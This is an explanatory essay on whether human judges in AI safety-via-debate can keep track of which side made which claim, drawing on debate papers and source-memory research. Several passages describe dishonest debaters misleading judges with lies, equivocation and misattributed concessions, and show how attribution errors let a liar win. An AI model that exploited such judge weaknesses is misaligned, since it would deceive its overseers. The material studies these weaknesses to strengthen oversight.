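# Can human judges keep track of which side claimed what in long AI debates?

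## How AI debate works and what it means to remember a source

AI safety debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, ideally a person, picks the side that seems right. Developers can then use the verdicts to train the systems. Proponents hope that an AI that has to defend its answers against an equally able opponent will learn to give true ones.

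In an AI debate, the judge reads alternating speeches from two sides. After a few rounds, the sides have made many claims, often about the same facts, and the right verdict can depend on which side made a particular claim. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether judges of AI debates keep track of this, so the evidence has to come from related research on memory for who said what, conversation and trials, mental effort, and how well people judge AI debates overall.

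### Why let two AIs argue it out

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the scores, and training steers the first model towards answers that would score well. This method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do so, the method trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

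*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) started from the same difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can judge others on sight without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point out a flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so the first AI needs a chance to reply. The AIs continue the exchange until they reach a statement simple enough for the person to check.

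Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full list of considerations about beaches and temperatures. If both sides choose their best move at every turn, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an opening move is strong but can watch two experts play on from it and count the score. They state that the scheme assumes it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, and they treat this assumption as a question for experiment.

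They also put the idea in mathematical form by replacing the judge with an algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the algorithm settles a question $q$ by computing $H(q)$. If Alice may supply a supporting argument $x$, it can settle questions of the form $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$, which ask whether some argument passes the check. If Bob may then choose the most damaging reply $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$, which asks whether some argument survives every reply. Each further turn extends the range of questions the algorithm can settle. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, best play on both sides can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however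 long it takes.

In this notation, the judge always knows who made each statement, because Alice's is $x$ and Bob's is $y$. A person who credits each side with the other's statement is in effect computing $H(q,y,x)$, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

### One debate from question to verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from short detective stories. Two AI debaters argue about who committed the crime. Both have access to the story, but the judge does not. One debater is assigned to accuse the real culprit, and the other to accuse an innocent suspect.

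The two sides then take turns speaking, three times each. Their opening statements describe the situation using facts that favour their own side, without accusing anyone. In turns three and four, the debaters make their accusations and challenge the competing explanation. Turns five and six are rebuttals, which may reinterpret the evidence but may not add to it. The judge reads the turns in order, must spend a minimum time on each, and can give a verdict only after marking all six as read. Because both debaters draw on the same set of facts and may not invent any, they can cite the same clue and interpret it differently.

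Researchers usually assign the answers, as here, so that they know which side is right and can count how often judges pick it. In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate version, "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. In another, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree with it.

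Developers turn verdicts into numbers so that they can train a model on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one AI solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, and an AI judge then gives eight separate votes. If six of the eight go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same model plays both parts, which is known as self-play, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of speech more likely in each part. A judge can also give a probability instead of a vote. Michael and colleagues, who used both human and AI debaters, scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, the debaters score about −0.51 and −1.74 respectively.

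After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Any regular error in the human verdicts would then spread to many debates that no person had read. For example, if human judges tended to credit the more fluent side with the other side's good points, the predictor could learn to do the same.

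### Turn order, questions and consultancy

Debates differ in what each debater can see when writing. With simultaneous turns, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. With sequential turns, the second debater also sees what the first has just written. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous turns because of earlier evidence that sequential turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings and sequential turns afterwards. They also held back each pair of speeches until both were ready, since a dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay could reveal which debater was dishonest.

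Whether debaters speak in turn or simultaneously affects how far apart a claim and its reply appear in the transcript the judge reads. Suppose Alice's speech always appears above Bob's in each round. In a sequential debate, Bob can answer Alice's claim in the very next speech. In a simultaneous debate, he has to wait until the next round, so his speech from the same round and Alice's next speech come between her claim and his reply.

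The judge's role also varies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic version in which the judge only reads the finished transcript, and an "interactive debate" in which the judge may comment after each round, ask for clarification or put a question to one debater. The judge's comments are added to the transcript for everyone to see. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had more control. They stated their current probabilities every round and decided when to stop, losing a small part of their score for each extra round. A judge who can ask questions could ask which side made a claim, but this helps only judges who notice that they are unsure.

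These debates are short. Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words, and Carro and colleagues asked for no more than 100 words in each of six speeches. A debate over a long proof or a large body of computer code could be many times longer.

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues allow the consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that the judge gets the same amount of text either way. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. A model trained on human ratings may occasionally mislead its raters, but the consultant tries to mislead the judge in half of its sessions. Elasky and colleagues object that consultancy is too weak a rival to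 debate when the expert must defend an answer it would not endorse, so they let the consultant argue for its own answer.

In consultancy, one advocate makes every argument, so the judge doesn't have to track which side claimed what. Debate adds an opponent's criticism and the work of keeping the two sides apart. A difference in accuracy between the two formats is the net effect of these two changes.

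### The statement, the speaker and the truth

Suppose two friends argue over dinner about whether a third should buy a flat, one for it and one against. A week later, the third friend recalls someone saying "the roof is only two years old". Recalling the remark, recalling which friend made it, and knowing whether it is true are three separate abilities. A surveyor could determine the roof's age without knowing about the argument.

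Any of these can fail without the others. The buyer may remember the remark but not who made it, or know who made it but be unable to tell whether it is true. The speaker can matter because praise for the roof, for example, carries more weight from the friend who opposed the purchase.

Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is memory for a piece of information itself, from source memory, which is memory for where, when or how a person learned it. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) gives the example of a diner who remembers enjoying a dish and needs to recall which restaurant served it. In a debate, item memory is remembering that a statement was made, and source memory is remembering which side made it.

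Attribution means assigning a claim to the side that made it. A judge can do this from memory, by looking at the transcript, or by guessing. In their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell use the word more broadly, for any judgement about where a thought or memory came from. In the theory they set out, memories carry no label naming their source, so people have to work it out.

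A count of correct attributions overstates source memory because guesses are often right. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* describes a standard kind of test. People see 64 objects, each in a kitchen or a bathroom, and later see the same objects mixed with 32 new ones. For each object, they say whether they saw it before and, if so, in which room. A statistical model then estimates item memory, source memory and guessing separately. In the simplest case, a judge who recognises a claim remembers its speaker with probability $d$ and otherwise picks one of two sides at random. The chance of a correct attribution is then $d + (1-d)/2$, so a judge who gets three in four attributions right remembers the speaker only half the time.

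*Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* treats memory for a statement separately from memory for having learned that it was true or false. A debate judge may likewise decide in the first round that a claim is false, and by the third round remember the claim but not that decision.

Following an argument, weighing it and noting who is speaking all draw on the same limited supply of attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on that supply. Experimenters can raise it by giving people a second task while they study, as in *Executive Resources and Item-Context Binding*. A debate judge already does several tasks at once without an added one.

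### Why a transcript does not settle the matter

*Remembering conversation in group settings* points out that ordinary conversations usually aren't recorded, so people have little chance to check what they remember. AI debates are usually written. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge's screen showed the whole transcript in one panel and the quoted passages in another, so judges could look up who had said something.

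The transcript lacks much of what makes speakers easy to tell apart in person, such as different faces and voices. In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides were the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the judge could not count on a difference in style and had to identify each side by its label and the position it argued.

Irving and colleagues worried about length from the start. They imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still be good enough, as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and then reading off the final score. They acknowledged that people working this way might be weaker judges or make more mistakes. A Go referee who has forgotten every move can also still tell whose stone is whose by colour, but a debate judge weighing a claim from two rounds back has to go back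 to it to see the speaker's name.

Judges need a reason to go back and check the transcript. A judge who has completely forgotten a claim will not look for who made it. One who remembers the claim but not the speaker knows what is missing and can look it up in a few seconds. The judge most at risk is sure that Alice made a claim that Bob actually made, and so sees no need to check.

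## What a judge must attribute correctly to reach a sound verdict

Mistaking who said something does no harm if the verdict would be the same either way. A verified quote, which software has checked word for word against the source text, is in the source whichever side quoted it. A sum that the judge can redo comes out the same whoever did it first. Michael and colleagues published an AI debate about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a short story, sells arms to two Cubans. Both debaters relied on Pashkov's line "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" and drew opposite conclusions from it. Forgetting which of them quoted it first would not have changed a judge's verdict.

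Other judgments are about whether a side contradicted itself, conceded a point, left an argument unanswered, failed to prove what it had to prove, or lied. A judge can't make them without knowing who said what.

### Judgments that depend on the speaker

Two incompatible statements are a self-contradiction only if the same side made both. If they came from opposite sides, they are an ordinary disagreement. A debater can also hide a contradiction by using one phrase in two senses. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe physics debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 with human debaters. One was about an iceberg containing an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the water spills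 over only if the total displacement of the ice and air increases. The honest debater could point out the switch, but this didn't reliably work. To follow the objection, a judge has to see that the same debater used the phrase in both senses.

A concession is a statement by one side that helps the other side's case. Michael and colleagues, for example, allowed GPT-4 to concede individual sub-claims but not its answer. A debater can also concede by not challenging a claim. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a photograph that the judge can't see, in which each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing that pixel. If he reveals no pixel, he concedes that she is right. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that any claim both debaters accept is true. A judge who loses track of the speakers may misapply this rule by mistaking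 a claim that one side made twice for one that both sides accept.

A judge must also keep track of which arguments each side left unanswered. In a version of the arms debate with human debaters, the judge ended 99% sure that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats, partly because the other side "hasn't contested any of" the evidence for this answer. To draw that conclusion, a judge has to know whose evidence it was and that none of the other side's later remarks answered it. Barnes and colleagues found that judges of their early, free-form debates had trouble telling which objections the debaters had dealt with. What an unanswered argument implies also depends on the rules. Competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they fail to answer, but Irving and colleagues want one exposed flaw to be enough to win, so a debater may ignore the opponent's other points without accepting them.

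The burden of proof is one side's duty to support its claim or lose the point, and a judge can apply it correctly only if they know which side made the positive claim. Michael and colleagues published a debate about the specialties of two doctors in a story. One debater said "Blood, Brain" and the other said "Unknown", and each accused the other of self-contradiction. The judge, "deeply confused by this round", fell back on "Unknown" because the first debater had no evidence about the second doctor's specialty.

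Finally, a judge may stop trusting a side that has lied. Under the original proposal, a debater caught in a lie should lose. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule and asked judges only to estimate which answer was right. Their judges still usually ruled strongly against a debater whose obvious lie was exposed. Distrust of one claim extends to everything else the same side has said, so a judge who blames the wrong side for a lie may discount that side's whole case.

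### A patch that leaves one case open

An invented debate shows how a single wrong attribution can change a verdict. A company has issued a patch for a program that receives files over the internet. Before the patch, a file name longer than 255 characters overran the memory reserved for it, which let an attacker take control of the program. Side A says the patch removes the flaw, and side B says it doesn't. The judge can't read the code. A coin toss before each round decides who speaks first. B goes first in rounds one and two and A in round three, so A has turns 2, 4 and 5.

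B opens by saying that the program copies file names in several places and that one new check can't protect them all. In turn 2, A replies that the check rejects every overlong name sent through the upload page. A adds that names inside zip archives don't pass through the check, but that few customers upload archives. In turn 3, B objects that the company tried the patch on only five names. A answers in turn 4 that one of the five had 256 characters, the shortest length that could cause trouble, and that the program rejected it. A begins the last round in turn 5 by saying that the program now checks every file name it receives, so the patch covers all cases. In turn 6, B points out that the company's previous patch for the same flaw failed, but doesn't mention archives.

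A judge who keeps track of which side said what can easily decide for B. A has admitted, against its own interest, that the check misses some names, and B has no reason to deny it. A's claim of full coverage contradicts that admission, and the contradiction also makes A's other assurances less credible.

Suppose the judge remembers A's admission about archives as B's remark. This is an easy mistake, because the remark is a criticism of the patch and B is the one arguing against it. The judge then believes that B raised archives as an objection, A replied in turn 5 that the program checks every name, and B dropped the point. The comment that few customers upload archives even sounds like a concession by B. B's remaining case is a complaint about the number of tests and the story of an old patch, so A probably wins, even though attackers can still get in through an archive. Getting one speaker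 wrong is enough to cause this error, even if the judge remembers every statement.

A more skilful B would have spent turn 6 on the contradiction and told the judge to reread turn 2.

### How the errors combine

Let $s$ be the probability that the judge attributes a given statement to the right side, and assume that a mistake about one statement makes a mistake about another neither more nor less likely. For a contradiction between two statements by A, there are three possible results:

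- With probability $s^2$, the judge gets both speakers right and sees that A contradicted itself.
- With probability $2s(1-s)$, the judge gets one speaker wrong and sees an ordinary disagreement.
- With probability $(1-s)^2$, the judge gets both wrong and thinks that B contradicted itself.

At $s = 0.9$, about the rate researchers have measured among listeners, these come to 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The judge misses almost one contradiction in five but hardly ever blames the wrong side. The 0.18 covers two equally likely errors. In one, the judge attributes the admission to B, as in the example. In the other, the judge attributes the claim of full coverage to B, and is more likely to notice that something is wrong because B would then be arguing against its own answer.

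The more statements a conclusion depends on, the less likely the judge is to attribute them all correctly. If a conclusion depends on who made each of five statements and $s = 0.9$, the judge gets all five right with probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. To get all five right nine times in ten, the judge would need an $s$ of about 0.98.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge who mixes up which side is defending which answer will get every speaker wrong at once. If $c$ is the covariance between getting the first speaker right and getting the second right, the three probabilities become $s^2 + c$, $2s(1-s) - 2c$ and $(1-s)^2 + c$. When all errors are of this kind, $c$ is $s(1-s)$, or 0.09 at $s = 0.9$. The judge then never mistakes the contradiction for a disagreement, but blames B in one debate out of ten.

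The value of $s$ also differs between statements. People who have forgotten who made a remark tend to attribute it to the side it favors, which is right for most claims but wrong for concessions. Suppose the judge attributes A's claim of full coverage correctly 95% of the time but A's admission only 70% of the time. The judge would then mistake A's self-contradiction for a disagreement between the two sides in almost a third of debates.

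If the judge looks back at the transcript and corrects a fraction $k$ of the wrong attributions, $s$ rises to $s + (1-s)k$, so correcting half of them would raise $s$ from 0.9 to 0.95. A cautious judge might always check the transcript before accusing a side of contradicting itself. That would prevent false accusations but would not recover any missed contradictions, because a judge who mistakes a contradiction for a disagreement between the two sides has no accusation to check.

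| Assumption | Judge sees that A contradicted itself | Judge sees a disagreement | Judge blames B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, $s = 0.9$ | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Judge swaps the sides completely in one debate in ten | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 70% for the admission, 95% for the later claim | 66.5% | 32% | 1.5% |
| $s = 0.9$, looking back corrects half the errors | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| $s = 0.9$, judge checks before every accusation | 82% | 18% | 0% |

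A debater can also prompt the judge to look again. In the arms debate between human debaters, the judge leaned 70% towards the wrong answer after the first round, partly because the judge thought the other side "didn't mention arms at all". That side had quoted a passage about "a cache of small arms", and it protested. The judge looked again, admitted the mistake the following week and moved to 60% for the right answer. This was possible because judges in this study gave their reasons after every round, where the debaters could read them. If the judge had read only a finished transcript, the debaters could not have objected.

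### The case for ignoring the speakers

One could object that a good judge shouldn't need to know who said what. Whether the program checks names inside archives depends on its code, not on who describes it. A judge who weighs speakers may reward a confident manner or punish a slip. AI debaters may not have reputations to weigh, since one model can argue both sides, as in Carro and colleagues' debates. On this view, the judge should remove the names from the transcript and ask what the evidence supports.

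Two transcripts from Michael and colleagues support this view. In a debate about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", the debater defending the right answer said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter. The opponent quoted a passage that placed them on Mars, and the debater admitted having read too quickly. The mistake had little to do with the question, but the judge called it the second "flat-out lie" from that side, said this alone was enough, and put 90% on the wrong answer. In another debate, the debater defending the right answer deliberately lied about who had shot a character. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge put 99% on the wrong answer. Both judges knew who had said what, but they would have done better to give it less weight.

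But the argument depends on the judge being able to evaluate the evidence without the speakers, and debate is meant for questions where the judge mostly can't. When the judge can't check a claim, who made it is part of the evidence. Human debaters in this study revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judge had to take the rest on trust or infer it from how the two sides behaved.

The patch example can put numbers on this. By Bayes' rule, a statement multiplies the odds that there is a gap by

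$$\frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{gap})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{no gap})}.$$

Suppose A would admit to a gap 20% of the time if there were one, for fear that B would expose a denial, and 1% of the time if there weren't. B, who gains from the accusation, would allege a gap 80% of the time if there were one and 40% of the time if there weren't. A's admission is therefore 20 times as likely if there is a gap, and it moves a judge who starts at even odds to a 95% probability that there is one. The same words from B are only twice as likely if there is a gap, and they move the judge to 67%. A judge who strips out the names cannot tell these two cases apart.

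An opponent's silence is informative for the same reason. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants, who have no opponent, quoted about 402 characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for human debaters. They suggest that debaters need less proof because an opponent's failure to refute a claim already supports it. They also consider a fallback in which judges decide only when one side has positively proved its case. This would come close to judging by evidence alone, and they acknowledge that it gives up some of the original proposal's power.

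Verdicts train the debaters, so developers also have a reason to care who lied, even when the lie doesn't help the judge answer the question. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could punish a debater whom the other side has shown to be misleading, even if the result no longer answers the original question. Barnes and colleagues went further and asked judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A proven lie then settles the debate, so the judge doesn't have to compare the overall strength of the two cases, which can be much harder. But under this rule, a judge who attributes the lie to the wrong side will rule for the liar.

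How much attribution matters therefore depends on how much the judge can check. If B could show the judge the line of code that copies names out of an archive, it would no longer matter who first mentioned archives. Without that line, A's admission is the best evidence the judge has.

### Judging only the last statement

Michael and colleagues recommend that judges decide based on the entire transcript. Under the 2018 proposal, the checkable statement the debaters finally reach can decide the debate by itself.

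Barnes and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. They then turn to the primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five and the honest one four. Finally, they disagree about the numbers above 5 and up to 10. The dishonest debater says two of these are prime, and the honest one says one. The judge can check these numbers without help, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules for the honest debater. To reach this verdict, the judge needs to know who said "two" in the last round, but not who said "nine" in the first.

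Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate transcript a verifier must inspect to decide the debate correctly. For a function computable by a circuit with $s$ gates (not the $s$ above), they prove that $\log(s) + 3$ bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as an oracle, a function that takes a single question and returns 0 or 1. An algorithm runs the debate and consults the oracle as rarely as possible. In this model, the person answers isolated questions and the algorithm keeps track of the two sides.

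A judge who rules only on the last step of a debate may still need to know what was said at the start. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that a certain lemma contains the first mistake, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Alice can't then reject the theorem, because she said that the first mistake came later. A judge who has forgotten this, or who thinks that Bob chose the lemma, may let her keep shifting her objection from one statement to another.

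An experiment in the same paper suggests how much such commitments help a judge. Two AI debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an AI judge. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance and 74.4% if it didn't. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Software held the liar to its digit, but in a debate in ordinary language, the judge may have to hold debaters to their claims from memory.

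Narrow judging also depends on the debaters narrowing the dispute. A judge who reads only the last three turns of the patch debate sees A's successful test, A's claim of full coverage and B's remark about the previous patch. The judge misses the admission in turn 2, so A wins. If B had spent turn 6 on the code that unpacks archives, the judge could have decided the case by checking whether that code measures the length of a name.

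## How people decide which speaker made a remembered statement

People can remember a remark without remembering who made it. In their 1993 review *Source Monitoring*, the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard theory, in which people infer the speaker from the details they recall with the remark and from what they know about the possible speakers. *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing* (Wulff, 2020) accordingly separates memory for the original occasion from judgment about who the speaker probably was.

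Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe to reopen and Bob argues that it isn't. In the first round, Alice mentions in passing that nobody has inspected the north cable. Two rounds later, the judge remembers the remark about the cable and has to decide who made it.

### From a remark to a speaker

A judge's chances of remembering who made a remark depend first on encoding, the forming of the memory while reading. People store a remark together with some of its surroundings, such as how it looked or sounded, when it came and how they felt about it. A judge may have noticed that the remark was near the top of the page and followed a point about traffic, but any details the judge missed can't help later.

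The next stage is retrieval. Ball (2014) describes a memory as a bundle of features, and says a reminder can revive some of them more strongly than others. If Bob writes "north cable" in his last speech, the phrase may bring back the earlier remark and the point about traffic, but not the speaker's name above them.

The judge then has to infer from these details who was speaking. If Alice was the one talking about traffic, the remark that followed was probably hers too. People can reason this out slowly but more often go by a quick impression. Plausibility also affects the decision. A complaint about an uninspected cable sounds like Bob, who wants the bridge to stay closed.

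Similar speakers make all three stages harder. The judge has fewer distinguishing details to store. A reminder then tends to bring back details that both speakers share, which don't help the judge decide which one made the statement.

Some conditions can help people remember who said something without helping them remember what was said. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) describes two experiments with this result. In one, by Rothkopf, Fisher and Billington, people watched three speakers on either one television monitor or three. They recalled the statements equally well, but were much better at naming the speaker with three monitors. In the other, Geiselman and Crawley found that knowing a speaker's personal history helped people remember who had read out a sentence, but not whether they had heard the sentence.

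Judges will probably find it hard to remember which of two copies of one AI model made a claim, because little distinguishes the copies except their labels, their positions on the page and the answers they defend. Labels and positions are easy to forget, but it is usually obvious which answer a remembered claim supports. Judges are therefore likely to attribute the claim to the side defending that answer, which is a mistake whenever the claim was a concession by the other side.

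### Two experimenters at a table

Schacter and colleagues measured how often healthy people remember a fact but credit it to the wrong person. Two women at opposite ends of a large table read statements to 24 students at the University of Toronto. The women read 54 invented facts, such as "Jane Fonda refuses to eat chicken", mixed with 18 well-known ones, one every six seconds. The researchers told the students to remember both the facts and who had read each one.

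Half the students took a test 20 minutes later and half came back after a week. They answered questions such as what Jane Fonda refuses to eat, and stated where they had learned each answer. The researchers had mixed in questions about common knowledge, so "school" or "television" was sometimes the right response. The students gave these sources for the invented facts that they recalled:

| Delay | Invented facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Outside source or a guess |
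|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| One week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

Even a week later, the students hardly ever forgot that one of the two women had told them a fact, but they often forgot which one. Schacter and colleagues call this source forgetting and distinguish it from source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not that anyone in the experiment supplied it. They found source amnesia mainly in eight patients with severe memory disorders, who showed it on about 40% of the facts they recalled, after delays of only seconds or minutes. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats but said she had read it in a newspaper.

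A debate judge is much more likely to suffer from source forgetting, since the judge knows the claim came from one of the two sides. The students' scores also include lucky guesses. If students who had forgotten the reader picked one of the two women at random, they truly remembered who read about three quarters of the recalled facts after 20 minutes, but only about a quarter after a week.

Familiarity with the subject helped. After 20 minutes, students named the right experimenter for 91% of the facts they recalled about people they knew a lot about, but for only 74% of those about people the researchers had invented. Judges may therefore have more trouble remembering who said what in debates on subjects they don't know. Schacter and colleagues also suggest that each experimenter may have read too many facts for students to keep the two sets apart easily. The same could happen in a long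 debate, where two speakers make dozens of claims.

In other respects the experiment was harder than judging a debate. The students had no transcript, and they couldn't tell from the content of a statement about Jane Fonda's diet which experimenter had made it. A debate judge can often work out who made a claim from its content, because most claims help the side that made them.

### Separating memory from guessing

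Psychologists separate memory from guessing with a statistical model called a multinomial processing tree. It divides each answer into a chain of hidden steps and gives each step a probability. William Batchelder and David Riefer developed models of this kind for source monitoring around 1990. In 1996, Ute Bayen, Kevin Murnane and Edgar Erdfelder published the version that most researchers now use.

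Suppose people label old and new statements as Alice's, Bob's or new. For a statement that Alice made, the model has four parameters:

- $D$ is the probability of detecting that the statement is old. This is item memory.
- $d$ is the probability of remembering the speaker of a detected statement. This is source memory.
- $b$ is the probability of guessing that an undetected statement is old.
- $g$ is the probability of guessing Alice when source memory is missing.

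A person can arrive at the correct answer "Alice" by detecting the statement and remembering its speaker, by detecting it and guessing the speaker, or by guessing both that it is old and that it was hers. Adding up these routes gives

$$P(\text{Alice}) = D\,[\,d + (1-d)\,g\,] + (1-D)\,b\,g.$$

The part in square brackets is the rate of correct attribution among detected statements. When the two possible guesses are equally likely, $g$ is one half, as in the simple formula for a random guesser. Some versions of the model use a separate guessing probability for undetected statements.

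Researchers can't observe these steps, so they look for the values that best reproduce people's answers. New statements are especially useful for estimating guessing because neither speaker made them, so anyone who attributes one to Alice must be guessing. *Process Dissociation as Source Monitoring* tested the estimates by varying how similar the sources and the new items were. The model fitted the data, and both $D$ and $d$ changed as expected.

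The formula shows how guessing can make concessions the hardest claims to attribute. Suppose the judge remembers the speakers of half the claims they recognise, so $d = 0.5$, and otherwise chooses the side that a claim seems to help nine times out of ten. Alice's remark that lorries crossed the bridge safely fits her side, so $g = 0.9$. Her remark about the uninspected cable sounds like Bob, so the chance of guessing Alice is only 0.1. The rates of correct attribution are

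$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55.$$

The judge remembers the speaker equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from guessing. To attribute the concession correctly 95% of the time despite such guesses, the judge would need to remember who made it with probability 0.94. In the software-patch debate, a judge with these rates and independent errors would recognise A's self-contradiction only about 52% of the time.

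A high overall score can hide poor accuracy on concessions. If one claim in ten is a concession, this judge attributes 91% of all claims correctly. Always guessing the side that a claim helps would raise the score to 95%, but the judge would then be right about only 50% of concessions. Guessing by plausibility is therefore sensible if the goal is to get most attributions right, but it works poorly for catching damaging admissions.

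### Do people really guess this way?

Experiments strongly support the idea that people who forget who made a statement guess based on who seems likely to have said it. Wulff describes one by Kuhlmann and colleagues, in which participants read statements they would expect from either a younger or an older adult. In related work, Wulff's examples of the two kinds were "I rarely get sick" and "I go to church every Sunday". A younger and an older speaker each made equal numbers of both kinds, so a statement's content gave no clue to who had made it. Participants who had forgotten the speaker still tended to choose the one whose age fitted the statement.

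Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, found the same bias in the test with objects in kitchens and bathrooms. Half of the objects were in the expected room, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, and half were in an unexpected one, such as shampoo in a kitchen. Across the two experiments, the 241 participants mistook a new object for an old one 1,013 times. In 70% of these cases, they assigned it to the expected room. They had never seen these objects, so they must have guessed the room.

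Schaper and Bayen found that people remember unexpected sources better than expected ones, contrary to the assumption that they remember both equally well. In the first experiment's control group, the estimate of $d$ was 0.63 for objects in the unexpected room and 0.27 for those in the expected one. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.51, but the advantage for unexpected rooms appeared in both experiments. Similarly, the judge might remember Alice's admission as hers because she was the speaker least expected to make it.

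Better memory can make up for biased guessing if the bias is mild. Schaper and Bayen estimated that participants guessed the expected room about 65% of the time. The following table applies the formula to their estimates and to the stronger bias assumed in the bridge debate:

| Assumption | Claim that fits its side | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| Equal source memory ($d = 0.5$), guesses favour the expected side 90% of the time | 95% | 55% |
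| Equal source memory ($d = 0.5$), guesses favour it 65% of the time | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Source memory as in Schaper and Bayen (0.27 and 0.63), guesses favour it 65% of the time | 74% | 76% |
| Source memory as in Schaper and Bayen (0.27 and 0.63), guesses favour it 90% of the time | 93% | 67% |

In the third row, concessions are no longer at a disadvantage. The participants' actual answers were less even. In the first experiment, the control group assigned 78% of objects from expected rooms to the right room, compared with 71% of those from unexpected rooms, counting only the old objects they recognised or guessed were old. Across all four groups in the two experiments, the gap ranged from about 5 to 11 percentage points. These answers differ from the third row partly because they include objects that participants only guessed were old, and partly because the row's estimates describe a typical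 participant rather than everyone's answers combined.

The experiments therefore support the direction of the gap in the worked case, but not its size. A 40-point gap requires people to have a strong guessing bias and to remember surprising statements no better than other statements.

### Which way debate is likely to push

Debate may well produce a stronger guessing bias than Schaper and Bayen's experiments with kitchens and bathrooms did. Half the objects in those experiments were in the wrong room, so anyone who relied on expectations would have been wrong half the time, but debaters rarely argue against themselves. According to *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*, people who guess a source draw both on general knowledge and on how often each source has gone with each type of item. They match their guesses to the proportions they have seen, which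 psychologists call probability matching. If nine in ten attacks on the bridge come from Bob, both general knowledge and experience favor guessing Bob.

This also limits how much a debate judge gains from knowing at the start which side defends which answer. In *Schematic knowledge changes what judgments of learning predict in a source memory task* (2009), people who knew the speakers' roles while studying were less likely to attribute a statement wrongly to the speaker whose role it fitted. Wulff likewise reports that people rely more on observed frequencies, and less on stereotypes, when they know who the speakers are during learning and intend to remember them. A debate judge may therefore be less biased than people in experiments that reveal the roles only later, but a judge who relies on observed frequencies will still guess Bob for most attacks on the bridge, because Bob made most of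 them.

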